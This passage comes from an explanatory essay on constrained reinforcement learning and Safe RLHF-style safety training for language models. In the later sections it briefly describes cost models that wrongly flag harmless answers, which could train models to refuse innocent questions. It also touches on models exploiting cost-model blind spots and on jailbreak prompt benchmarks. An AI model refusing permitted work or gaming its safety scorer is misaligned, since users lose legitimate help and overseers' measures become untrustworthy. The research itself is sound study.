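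The policy is still always learning from a weighted sum, though. In the first three rounds, three extra parcels make up for a broken vase exactly as they did under a fixed penalty, and the constraint raises the penalty only afterwards. The result also depends on when training stops. The policy from round 3 breaks twice as many vases as the owner allows, and the policy from round 4 delivers 1.5 fewer parcels than it could.

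### Is a constraint only a weight in disguise?

If training always uses some weight, a designer could perhaps find the right weight and drop the constraint. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (2020) takes roughly this view. It accepts that a designer can typically build constraints into the reward, but defends constraints because they are often much easier to specify.

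*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) provides the best theoretical support for this view. For any multiplier λ ≥ 0, let g(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy can reach. A feasible policy keeps the constrained quantity at or below its limit d, so its Lagrangian is at least as high as its return. Therefore, g(λ) is an upper bound on the best feasible return. The dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest bound, and the duality gap is the difference between that bound and the best feasible return.

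For the robot, g(λ) is the larger of 8 and 11 − λ, plus 0.5λ:

- g(2) = 9 + 1 = 10
- g(3) = 8 + 1.5 = 9.5
- g(4) = 8 + 2 = 10

The lowest bound is 9.5, at λ = 3. This is also the best return within the limit, so the gap is zero.

Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero whenever the rewards are bounded and some policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). The main step is to show that some policy achieves any given weighted average of two policies' expected totals. A graph of the best return against the limit therefore has no dents, for the same reason that randomising removed the dents from the Pareto front in the second section. For the robot, this graph is the straight line 8 + 3d between d = 0 and d = 1, and its slope is the multiplier. Neural networks can't represent every policy exactly, but the proof extends to them with an error that shrinks as the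 approximation improves.

Paternain and colleagues conclude that varying the weights produces the same Pareto front as varying the limits. They add that the relation between a particular limit and its weight is complicated, so finding the weight by hand can be as hard as solving the original problem.

Putting the optimal multiplier into the reward and training as usual does not guarantee a policy that stays within the limit. Szepesvári calls the belief that it does the "scalarization fallacy" in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). At λ = 3, the careful policy scores 8, the hasty policy scores 11 − 3 = 8, and every mixture of the two also scores 8, so ordinary training may return any of them. The hasty policy is a correct solution to the weighted problem, but it reaches twice the limit.

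He compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each option a third of the time, Alice gets the same expected result whatever she does. But if she always plays rock, Bob can beat her by switching to paper. Bob's strategy corresponds to the multiplier λ. A policy solves the constrained problem only if it still holds up when the multiplier can change in response, and a reward with λ fixed at 3 cannot test this.

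*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no fixed weights work. An agent moves between three places, R0, R1 and R2. From R0 it must go to R1 or R2, and from either of those it can stay or return to R0. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each of R1 and R2, and otherwise as much time as possible at R0. The solution is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability, which gives each place a third of the time.

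A weighted sum gives the agent 1 point for each step at R0, λ₁ for each step at R1 and λ₂ for each step at R2. There are three cases:

- If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to R0 whenever it can and spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the other two.
- If the larger weight is above 1, the agent goes to that place and stays there.
- If both weights equal 1, every policy scores the same, so the reward gives no information about what to do.

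(If one weight equals 1 and the other is lower, the agent has no reason to visit the place with the lower weight often enough.)

These results are compatible because zero duality gap means only that the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value. Every optimal policy for the constrained problem also maximises the weighted reward at the optimal multiplier, but other policies may maximise it too. When only one policy does, the two problems have the same solution. In the speed example, λ = 4 gives speed 2 as the only solution, so the constraint has the same effect as a fixed weight of 4.

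Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect ties to be widespread. Constrained problems often have only solutions that randomise, while the weighted problem is unconstrained and so always has a best policy that doesn't. When every solution to the constrained problem randomises, the weighted problem must have several best policies. The amount of randomising can be small, however. Szepesvári cites a result from Altman's book that, in a finite problem with n constraints, some best policy randomises in at most n situations.

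Even the agreement in values depends on the setting. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) considers agents that must meet a limit without knowing exactly how the environment behaves. It constructs an example with a nonzero duality gap, in which a transition probability can lie anywhere between two bounds. The gap disappears when the bounds are equal.

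### Constraints as preferences

A single reward also cannot replace the constraint if it has to rank policies correctly, not just identify a best one. Bowling and colleagues show this with a preference reversal, which the robot example can reproduce. With a limit of 0.5 vases, the owner prefers the careful policy to the hasty one, which is not feasible. Mixing each policy half and half with the careful one reverses this preference. The first mixture is still the careful policy, with 8 parcels, while the second averages 9.5 parcels and 0.5 vases, which is feasible and better. The reversal violates the independence axiom, so no single reward can represent the owner's preferences.

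*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion for a wider class of goals, which includes constrained MDPs. It shows that no fixed reward that depends only on the situation and action can express this class. Lagrangian training avoids this limitation because its multiplier keeps changing, which changes the agent's reward over time.

This is a real but limited exception to the reward hypothesis from the second section. Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is too narrow for problems with constraints on expected returns. He also points out that an algorithm for such problems can reuse ordinary single-reward methods for its policy updates, and argues that researchers should keep prioritizing those methods.

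### Keeping the multiplier after training

If no single weight gives the right policy, the agent can take the multiplier λ as an extra input. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues train a policy this way, so that it learns how to act for every value of λ. After training, the agent keeps measuring the constrained quantities and updating λ, which changes its behaviour.

In the three-place example, the multiplier λ₁ then tracks how far the agent has fallen behind on its visits to R1. When the shortfall is large enough, λ₁ rises above the other weights and the agent goes to R1. Because λ can't fall below zero, the agent can build up only limited credit by over-complying, so a long period of good behaviour can't offset an equally long period of violations.

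An agent of this kind provably meets its limits in the long run with probability one if Slater's condition holds, the rewards are bounded and the agent's measurements are accurate on average. Its task reward may fall short of the best possible by an amount proportional to the step size η. In a test with 1,000 runs of ten steps, the policy at R1 switched between always staying and always leaving. Neither policy is the solution, but over all runs the agent spent exactly a third of its time at R1.

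A larger test used a square area with four regions that the agent had to monitor for at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time. After a million training iterations, the agent met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. The task had no separate reward to maximise, so the test did not measure how much task reward the agent would lose by meeting the requirements.

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also adds a running total of the constraint to what the agent observes. It contrasts its reward with an earlier design by Sootla and colleagues, which aims to keep the agent within its limit with probability one by making the reward minus infinity once the agent has used up its allowance. The newer method instead uses the change in a potential that depends on the running total, which keeps the reward bounded. As with the potential-based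 rewards in the previous section, the sum of these changes depends only on the running total at the start and end.

### Safety Gym and the case against hand-tuned weights

In November 2019, OpenAI released *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated tasks for constrained training. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, gives two reasons for preferring constraints to fixed penalties. First, a designer can't work out before training which penalty weight will produce the desired level of safety. If the weight is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, even a weight that leads to a safe final policy does nothing to keep the agent safe while it learns.

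Safety Gym has 18 benchmark environments, each with a task reward and separate safety costs. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route. Ray and colleagues recommend three measures: the final policy's task performance, whether it meets the cost limits, and the average cost over all of training. The third measure would count the three vases that the delivery robot breaks before its multiplier first exceeds 3.

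They compared two standard algorithms that ignored the costs, versions of the same algorithms with a Lagrange multiplier, and Constrained Policy Optimization, which recalculates the penalty weight from scratch at each update. To their surprise, Constrained Policy Optimization did poorly compared with the Lagrangian methods. The comparison is useful evidence about how to enforce a limit, but it doesn't directly test whether constraints work better than weights because it didn't include a carefully tuned fixed penalty.

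Roy, Girgis and colleagues start from the same frustration with reward design in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained RL*. They illustrate it with examples of unforeseen behaviour from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions*, the source of the CoastRunners boat, and from Ubisoft La Forge, a video game company's research group. For the delivery robot, a direct specification would be "break at most one vase in twenty shifts". A reward designer would instead have to write "a vase is worth 3 parcels" and then train the robot to find out how many vases it breaks. An owner can check the direct specification against the robot's record without knowing what else the robot could have done.

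Constraints don't guarantee that the designer has measured the right thing. Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constraints only move this problem from the reward to the cost function. They reply that a system can learn costs from human judgements just as it can learn rewards. They also expect costs to transfer better between tasks, since "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever a robot is building. They present this as a conjecture, and it does not remove the objection, because a limit on broken vases still doesn't stop an agent from breaking a mirror.

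### Safe RLHF

Training language models involves a similar conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, since a model that refuses to answer is usually safe but not helpful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) were, to their knowledge, the first to apply constrained reinforcement learning to training on human feedback (RLHF).

The method separates helpfulness and harmlessness from the start. Crowdworkers first label each answer as safe or unsafe, and an answer is safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then compare pairs of answers twice, once for each goal. For the question "How to become a serial killer", well-organised instructions win on helpfulness and a refusal wins on harmlessness. If the crowdworkers had given only one overall preference, they would have had to decide for themselves how much weight to give each goal.

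Dai and colleagues train a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harmlessness ones. The cost model also learns from the safety labels, which push its score above zero for harmful answers and below zero for harmless ones. The original aim was to maximise the average reward while keeping the cost of every answer at or below zero. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for all possible answers, they replaced it with a condition on the average:

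(average cost) + d ≤ 0

A larger d makes the condition stricter. With d = 1, for example, the average cost must be −1 or lower. Because the condition applies to the average, very safe answers can offset harmful ones, which the next section covers.

Training then alternates between updating the language model and updating the multiplier, as in the robot example. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that process images as well as text, explains how the two signals combine. Reward has a weight of 1/(1 + λ), and cost has a weight of λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 1 they count equally, and at λ = 3 reward has a quarter of the total weight. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the updates from growing as λ rises, but the combination is still a weighted sum.

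Dai and colleagues applied the whole procedure three times to Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. From the second round on, they added prompts that researchers had written to try to provoke harmful answers. Human evaluators found the final model both more helpful and less harmful than the original. The new data could also explain that improvement, so the more relevant test is their comparison of the adaptive multiplier with a fixed combination of reward and cost. They report that the multiplier handled the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness better.

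Later work keeps the constraint but enforces it differently. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) criticises Safe RLHF for the resources it needs to train a reward model, a cost model and the language model. Its alternative builds on direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates its answer.

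Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, drop the multiplier update, which they consider unstable and a burden to tune. They return to a one-sided penalty with a fixed weight, applied to the average cost. Their theorem limits the violation to ε if the weight is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible size of a reward. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, breaking the limit can gain at most R_max in reward, so the penalty for a violation larger than ε would exceed the gain. (If rewards can also be negative, the possible gain doubles, and the same argument requires a weight of 2R_max/ε.) For rewards between 0 and 10 and a permitted violation of 0.1, the weight would have to be at least 100. In practice they use a moderate weight that doesn't depend on R_max, so the theorem does not necessarily cover the models they train.

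Pandit and colleagues also criticise the cost model in Safe RLHF. In one example, someone writing a novel asks how a character could pick a lock, and is told that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith or wait. Pandit and colleagues label this answer safe, but the cost model scores it 0.80, well into the unsafe range. They attribute the error to sensitivity to keywords and to the use of comparisons, in which one of two harmless answers must count as more harmful. Five answers provide ten comparisons but only five safety labels, and the imbalance grows with the number of answers. A multiplier would enforce a limit on this score even when the score is wrong, which could teach the language model to avoid harmless answers about locks.

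### Which limit, and can the agent meet it?

An owner can probably say how many broken vases per month are acceptable. The average score of a learned cost model has no everyday meaning, so choosing a limit for it may take as much trial and error as choosing a weight. The owner can check the limit using the final multiplier, λ. If λ settles near 1,000, the robot delivers about 1,000 fewer parcels for each vase the limit saves, and the owner can decide whether that is reasonable.

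A limit can also be impossible to meet. If uneven floors mean that even the slowest robot breaks 0.2 vases per shift, it will exceed a limit of 0.1 by at least 0.1 in every round. With η = 0.8, the multiplier then rises by at least 0.08 per round for as long as training continues. The parcel reward gradually loses its influence on training, and the robot still exceeds the limit.

With one constraint, the designer can test for this by training a policy to minimise the cost alone and checking whether it gets below d. Szepesvári notes that if the policy is not allowed to randomise, the question becomes NP-hard, which means no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time. The restriction matters in practice because randomising can be difficult to justify to customers or regulators, for instance in a self-driving car.

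A limit of zero causes a different problem. The robot can meet the limit by driving carefully, but it can't do better than zero, so the multiplier λ can never fall. Each vase the robot breaks by accident while exploring raises λ permanently, and after enough accidents the robot may be far more cautious than necessary.

### Unstable multipliers

The robot in the table switches policy as soon as the multiplier crosses 3, but a neural network needs time to relearn. If each switch takes five more rounds, the robot keeps its hasty policy until λ has climbed to 5.2, then keeps its careful policy until λ has dropped to 0.8. It breaks one vase per shift for eleven rounds, then none for eleven rounds, so the average is still exactly 0.5 vases per shift.

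Calvo-Fullana and colleagues observed such a delay when they trained an agent on the three-place problem by updating the policy and the multiplier together. The multiplier for R1 passed 1 after about 382,000 runs, but the policy changed only after about 390,000. In the meantime, the multiplier grew much larger than with their own method, and the temporary violations were larger too.

Researchers disagree about whether the policy or the multiplier should adapt faster. Paternain and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, where the policy adapts quickly and the multiplier slowly. Szepesvári argues that the policy should be the slower one if the goal is a single good policy. He simulated a problem with two actions in which the agent should choose each half the time. Only the slower one settled down. With a slow multiplier, the policy kept swinging between always choosing one action and always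 choosing the other. The policy did approach the right mixture when it was the slower one, though gradually and with oscillations. When he wrote, Szepesvári had not seen a complete analysis of this slow-policy approach.

Another remedy is to average over all the policies from training, which in theory gives the right mixture. A designer can do this by storing the policies and picking one at random, but that is impractical for large models. Averaging the networks' parameters instead doesn't generally produce a network that behaves like the mixture. Most designers will therefore deploy a single policy, and they need to check that policy against the limit, because the average over training can meet the limit even when the deployed policy breaks it.

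## Can a constraint hold on average and still be broken in individual cases?

A constraint can hold on average and still be broken in individual cases, because cases well inside the limit offset cases that exceed it. The robot in the previous section met its average limit of 0.5 broken vases per shift by breaking one vase every other shift. A language model can likewise meet a limit on average across prompts while exceeding it on some of them.

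### Weak and strong regret

Regret is a running total of how far an algorithm falls short while it learns. For a constraint, let x_k be the expected cost of the policy in episode k minus the limit. It is positive when the policy violates the constraint and negative when the policy over-complies. Müller and colleagues distinguish two totals after K episodes:

- weak regret: x₁ + x₂ + … + x_K
- strong regret: [x₁]+ + [x₂]+ + … + [x_K]+

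If the violations alternate between +1 and −1, weak regret is 0 after any even number of episodes K. Strong regret is K/2, because half of the episodes add 1 and the other half add nothing. After 1,000 episodes it is 500, and it keeps growing at the same rate.

The task reward has its own weak and strong regret, based on the gap in reward between each policy and the best policy within the limit. In the robot example, the best policy delivers 9.5 parcels per shift on average. A hasty shift delivers 1.5 more parcels than this but exceeds the limit by 0.5 vases, while a careful shift delivers 1.5 fewer and stays 0.5 vases below the limit. A robot that alternates between the two therefore has zero weak regret on both parcels and vases, the same as if it had followed the best policy on every shift. Its strong regret grows by an average of 0.75 parcels and 0.25 vases per shift.

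Theorists look for algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than K, so that the average per episode shrinks towards zero. An episode that exceeds the limit by at least ε adds at least ε to strong regret, so if strong regret is B, at most B/ε episodes can exceed the limit by that much. For example, if strong regret is 1,000 after a million episodes, at most 10,000 of them, or 1%, can exceed the limit by 0.1 or more. Weak regret doesn't limit the number of violations in this way, since it can be zero when half of the episodes are unsafe.

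### Why the multiplier keeps swinging

Suppose the robot follows the hasty policy with probability x and the careful one otherwise. It then delivers 8 + 3x parcels and breaks x vases on average, so the Lagrangian is

8 + 3x − λ(x − 0.5)

This is a straight line in x with slope 3 − λ, so the best x is 1 when λ is below 3 and 0 when λ is above 3. At λ = 3 every mixture ties, as before, so the objective doesn't favour the correct answer, x = 0.5. A smaller step size doesn't help, because each policy update still sets x to 0 or 1.

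In 2020, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta proved that algorithms based on linear programming can keep strong regret to the order of √K, but these algorithms need a lot of computation when there are many states and actions. For methods that use a multiplier, which need less computation, they could bound only weak regret. They attributed this to the method's oscillations rather than to a limitation of their proof, and left open whether any multiplier method could achieve strong regret that grows more slowly than K.

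### First answer: a quadratic penalty

*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* gave a partial answer in 2023, using a method called the augmented Lagrangian. In each round, the algorithm looks for the policy that maximises

J_r(π) − (1/2η) × ([λ + η(J_c(π) − d)]+)²

It then updates the multiplier in the usual way. Because the penalty is now curved, the best x can lie between 0 and 1. For the robot it is x = 0.5 + (3 − λ)/η, or the nearer of 0 and 1 if the formula gives a value outside that range. The table compares both methods from the previous section's starting point, with λ = 2 and η = 0.8.

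| Round | Plain method: λ | Expected vases | Augmented method: λ | Expected vases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 1 | 2.4 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

The paper proves that, with high probability, strong regret grows no faster than √K, apart from logarithmic factors, for both the task and the constraints. But the algorithm has to start with a policy that is strictly inside every limit, and it must know a lower bound on the margin by which the policy satisfies them. For a racing car that must stay on the track, this could be a policy that drives very slowly. The algorithm repeats this policy for an initial period to learn about the environment. A smaller margin requires a longer initial period, and when the margin is small, halving it roughly quadruples the length of the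 period.

The quadratic term also makes each round harder to compute, because the algorithm must solve a series of ordinary reinforcement learning problems instead of one. With the settings in the proof, the bound on the number of problems grows with the fifth power of the episode count after the initial period, so doubling that count multiplies the bound by 32.

### Second answer: regularisation

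In 2024, Müller and colleagues kept the cheap alternating updates and removed the need for a known safe policy. Their algorithm requires only that some policy strictly inside the limits exists. They add two terms to the Lagrangian:

τ × (entropy of the policy) + (τ/2) × λ²

The entropy term favours more random choices, so the policy now moves gradually from one option to the other instead of jumping. The multiplier λ is chosen to minimise the expression, so the squared term pulls it slightly towards zero at every update. Together, the two terms damp the swings.

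However, the damping moves the solution. In the robot example with τ = 0.1, the two sides balance at about 0.79 broken vases per shift, well above the limit of 0.5. With τ = 0.01, they balance at about 0.53. A smaller τ brings the answer closer to the limit but weakens the damping, so the algorithm needs smaller steps and more episodes. The proof sets τ to K^(−1/7), where K is the planned number of episodes, so τ shrinks as K grows.

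Müller and colleagues prove that strong regret then grows no faster than about K^0.93 over K episodes, for the task and for every constraint. This was the first such guarantee for an efficient algorithm of this type, but it is weak. The bound on the average violation falls in proportion to K^(−0.07), so reducing it to a tenth takes more than 100 trillion times as many episodes, compared with 100 times as many for a bound of √K. The result shows that violations eventually fade, but it doesn't give a practical estimate of when. When they published, it was still unknown how much a better analysis could close the gap to √K.

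Their experiments suggest that the regularised algorithm performs better than the theorem guarantees. They generated small random problems with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, and made the reward conflict with a single constraint. The unregularised algorithm kept violating the constraint for as long as they ran it, and a higher learning rate made the swings faster but no smaller. With regularisation, the swings died down and strong regret grew more slowly than the number of episodes.

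The unregularised algorithm scored better on weak regret, so a researcher who looked only at that measure would have picked it, even though it never stops breaking the limit.

Müller and colleagues chose the settings for these runs by experiment. With the theorem's values, the benefit takes many episodes to appear. The runs also used tiny problems with a built-in conflict, so they show that the swings can persist but not how often they do in large neural networks.

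Neither algorithm guarantees safety in every episode. Without further information from the designer, an agent in an unknown environment can't identify an unsafe action until someone has tried it.

### Strong regret still averages over chance

Strong regret clips each policy's expected cost, which is itself an average. The augmented method in the table settles on a policy in which the robot flips a coin before every shift. Its expected cost is 0.5, so its strong regret stops growing, but the robot still breaks a vase on half of its shifts. The alternating robot breaks just as many vases, but its strong regret keeps growing.

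The two robots are equally bad for an owner who only counts broken vases. The difference matters when the owner keeps a single policy after training, because every later policy of the coin-flipping robot meets the limit on average, but only half of the alternating robot's policies do. An owner who cares about each shift has to limit the outcomes themselves, which the last part of this section covers.

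### Safety compensation across prompts

Peng and colleagues illustrate safety compensation with two answers with costs of −10 and 5, where any cost above zero counts as unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the constraint, but the second answer is unsafe. They call such a model "expected safe". A "critically safe" model keeps the cost of every answer at or below zero.

The gap between these standards can be large in trained models. When Peng and colleagues applied Safe RLHF, the constrained method from the previous section, to Llama 3.2-3B, the model's answers had an average cost of −6.92, but 23% of them were unsafe by the same cost scores.

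Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), clips each answer's cost before averaging:

- clip outside the average: [(−10 + 5)/2]+ = 0
- clip inside the average: ([−10]+ + [5]+)/2 = 2.5

The second quantity is zero only if no answer exceeds the limit, so a very safe answer to one prompt can't offset a harmful answer to another. It also can't fall below zero, so no model satisfies the new constraint with any margin. Slater's condition therefore fails, and the theory behind ordinary multiplier methods no longer applies. Peng and colleagues instead use a penalty weight that rises with each violation, up to a cap, and never falls.

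Training can't just clip the advantage, because an answer with below-average cost may still be unsafe. RePO therefore classifies each answer in a batch as safe or unsafe by its actual cost. The update uses only helpfulness for safe answers, and combines helpfulness and cost for unsafe ones, with the same weights as Safe RLHF. With λ capped at 15, as it was for Alpaca-7B, helpfulness keeps at least a sixteenth of the weight. RePO thus removes cancellation between prompts, but an unsafe answer's helpfulness can still offset part of its own safety penalty.

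### How well does the inner clip work?

The most direct test starts with a model that already meets the average limit. Peng and colleagues selected prompts on which Alpaca-7B had an average cost below zero, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. They then trained it with each method, using five random seeds. At the end, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with only a few under RePO. The theory predicts this, because the multiplier is unlikely to rise much when the average cost is already within the limit.

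They also compared the finished models on test prompts. The table gives the share of answers that each judge rated safe.

| Model and training | Safe by the cost model | Safe by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before safety training | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, before safety training | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | 76.74% | 45.91% |
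| Llama 3.2-3B, RePO | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The same cost model supplied the training signal and produced the first column of results, so a high score there could partly mean that the language model had learned what the cost model fails to detect. GPT-4o is a more independent judge, and its ratings favour RePO by a wider margin. Its ratings are much lower for every model, but most of the prompts used in that evaluation came from other datasets, so the drop doesn't measure how far the models exploited the cost model.

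The choice of judge can change the ranking. SACPO, a third method, trains on preference pairs for one goal and then for the other. On Alpaca-7B it did worse than Safe RLHF according to the cost model (80.72% safe) but better according to GPT-4o (59.50%). RePO came first on both measures, which makes its lead more credible.

The clip probably explains much of RePO's improvement over Safe RLHF, but other differences in training could explain some of it. Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of the clip alone, but for Alpaca-7B they used a Safe RLHF model that its developers had already released, and for Llama 3.2-3B they trained RePO with a learning rate two and a half times as high as Safe RLHF's.

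### The case for clipping the average

In Certifiable Safe RLHF, Pandit and colleagues average over each batch before applying the clip. They reject enforcing the constraint on each answer because that would require controlling the worst violation among all the answers a model could give, which they expect would make training brittle.

This objection applies to the ideal of a critically safe model. A language model usually gives every possible text some probability, however small, so if any harmful answer exists, no such model is critically safe. But RePO averages the clipped costs of the answers in a batch rather than searching for the worst answer, so one extreme answer affects the average only in proportion to its clipped cost and frequency.

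A better argument for the outer clip is that cost models are inaccurate. Suppose a harmless answer has a true cost of −1, and the cost model's score is too high by 2 half the time and too low by 2 otherwise. The scores are then 1 and −3, and their average of −1 brings no penalty. If each score is clipped first, the scores become 1 and 0, and the harmless answer gets an average penalty of 0.5 because the errors no longer cancel.

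How much this matters depends on the cost model. In a test on 1,000 labelled answers, Pandit and colleagues found that the Safe RLHF cost model wrongly flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones. With that model, an inner clip would punish mostly harmless text. But not every cost model has this problem. One that Peng and colleagues trained on data from the same project classified about 86% of answers correctly. In their main experiment, RePO also slightly raised the helpfulness score of Alpaca-7B, which is some evidence against widespread refusals. However, most of the prompts for GPT-4o asked for something harmful or controversial, so they are a poor test of how a model treats innocent questions.

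The outer clip also has a weakness, because it lets safe answers offset unsafe ones in the same batch. The new cost model of Pandit and colleagues scores each answer from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). With a limit of 0.5, a batch in which half of the answers score 1 and half score 0 averages exactly 0.5 and receives no penalty. Bounded scores limit this effect, since one safe answer can offset at most one answer with a score of 1. On an unbounded scale, one answer at −99 can offset 99 answers at +1.

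Smaller batches also leave less room for costs to offset each other, even though the formula stays the same. If the answers with costs of −10 and 5 fall into the same batch, the penalty is zero. If each forms its own batch, the penalties are 0 and 5, just as with the inner clip.

Once the model is trained, Pandit and colleagues themselves clip each answer separately. They generate ten answers to a prompt and choose the one with the highest value of

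reward − λ[cost − d]+

A safe answer to another prompt does not affect this choice. The stated justification is that the inner clip is the stricter of the two. On 80 prompts, a human expert judged 76 of the selected answers safe, compared with 49 of the answers from Safe RLHF.

The training experiments separate the effect of the new cost model from that of the new penalty. Human evaluators judged answers to prompts the researchers had collected and to 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, an external benchmark of attempts to trick models into giving harmful answers.

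| Cost model | Training method | Safe on their own prompts | Safe on JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Multiplier | 64.0% | 57.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty, clipped average | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| New | Multiplier | 75.3% | 71.0% |
| New | Fixed penalty, clipped average | 93.6% | 91.5% |

Replacing only the cost model helped more than replacing only the penalty, and replacing both helped most. These results support the clipped average over an adaptive multiplier, but they don't compare it with clipping each answer separately. The safety rates of RePO and Certifiable Safe RLHF aren't comparable because the prompts and judges differ.

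The fixed weight still needed tuning. At λ = 30, every answer in one test fell within the safe region, but many were much less helpful. When the weight varied between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe.

### Limits on individual outcomes

A designer who cares about individual outcomes can write the constraint in other ways. A statewise constraint must hold in every situation the agent can reach. A chance constraint caps the probability of a violation. A tail-risk constraint limits the conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst few percent of outcomes.

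Three robots illustrate the differences. The first breaks one vase on half of its shifts, the second breaks three vases on one shift in ten, and the third breaks 50 vases on one shift in a hundred. They break none on their other shifts.

| Robot | Average per shift | Chance of more than one | Average of worst 5% of shifts | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vase, every second shift | 0.5 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
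| Three vases, one shift in 10 | 0.3 | 10% | 3 | 3 |
| 50 vases, one shift in 100 | 0.5 | 1% | 10 | 50 |

All three robots meet a limit of 0.5 broken vases per shift on average. If the owner allows at most a 5% chance of breaking more than one vase in a shift, the second robot fails but the third passes, because a chance constraint ignores the size of a violation. Whether the third robot breaks 10 vases or 50 in a bad shift makes no difference to the result. Limiting the worst 5% of shifts to an average of two broken vases rules out both the second and third robots, as does a limit of one on every shift.

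The tail measure uses a one-sided penalty inside an average. If X is the cost of a shift and α is the share of shifts in the tail, it equals the smallest value, over all thresholds t, of

t + (average of [X − t]+)/α

Good shifts outside the tail can't offset bad ones. But shifts inside the tail are still averaged. The third robot's worst 5% of shifts include four without any breakage for every one in which it breaks 50 vases, so the average is only 10.

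### What stricter limits cost

The strictest constraints may leave no acceptable policy, just as the absolute priority in the second section kept the robot in its dock. A chance or tail-risk constraint lets the robot work if the permitted risk is large enough.

A statewise constraint also restricts what an agent can do in earlier states. Suppose a van must never exceed 30 km/h in a school zone and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Slowing from 60 km/h to 30 km/h takes about 21 metres, so if the van is still travelling at 60 km/h when it is 10 metres from the zone, it will break the limit whatever it does. The van must therefore avoid that situation too, which requires predicting its braking distance.

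Rare violations are also expensive to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a robot exceeds its limit on fewer than 1% of shifts, an owner needs about 300 independent shifts without a violation. For 0.1%, the number is about 3,000. Estimates of the worst 5% use only one shift in 20, and they can miss a disaster altogether. The third robot has a 37% chance of completing 100 shifts without breaking anything, after which its estimated tail risk would be zero. (Its estimated average would be zero too, so an average limit doesn't avoid this problem.)

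No number of shifts without a violation can prove that one is impossible. To rule violations out, the designer needs reliable knowledge of the system, such as the van's top speed and braking distance, or a separate mechanism that blocks the forbidden action. Designers have little knowledge of this kind about language models, because nobody can list every prompt or check every possible answer.

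## Do minimum, product and priority rules prevent compensation?

These rules prevent some forms of compensation, but each allows others. Under the minimum, gains on any term except the worst don't raise the combined reward. Under a product, no gain can make up for a score of zero. A priority rule protects the first term no matter how much the other terms lose. Such rules are called non-compensatory because good scores on other terms can't always make up for a bad score on one.

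The delivery robot from the second section can take ten parcels to one floor and none to the other, or four to each. No choice of weights gives the balanced policy the highest score, but several simple rules do.

| Rule | A: (10, 0) | B: (4, 4) | C: (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Minimum | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Product | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| MORE | −1.00 | −0.04 | −1.00 |
| SFELLA | 2.40 | 3.22 | 2.40 |

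The last two rules bend each term with a curve before adding the results.

### The minimum and Chebyshev rules

Under the minimum rule, the score is min(x₁, …, xₙ), so extra parcels on the lower floor can't offset neglect of the upper one. But (4, 4) and (4, 9) both score 4, so the robot has no reason to deliver five more parcels even when they cost nothing. The Chebyshev rule from the second section can have the same problem. It minimises the largest value of

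wᵢ(zᵢ − xᵢ)

where zᵢ is the ideal score on term i and wᵢ its weight. One repair is to add a small multiple of the plain sum. With a multiple of 0.01, (4, 9) scores 4.13 and (4, 4) scores 4.08. This also brings back a little compensation, since the robot would now give up one parcel on the worse floor for slightly more than 100 on the other.

The minimum also depends on how the designer measures each term. With both floors counted in parcels, (4, 4) beats (6, 3). If the designer counts the upper floor in kilograms, at 5 kg per parcel, the same outcomes become (4, 20) and (6, 15), and the second wins. The designer still has to decide which levels of different terms are equally bad.

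The choice matters most when one term is a penalty. Suppose x₁ is the number of parcels and x₂ is minus the number of broken vases. Then x₂ is never above x₁, so the minimum is always x₂ and parcels never count. The careful robot, with 8 parcels and no broken vases, scores 0, the same as a robot that never leaves its dock.

### Curves that make losses expensive

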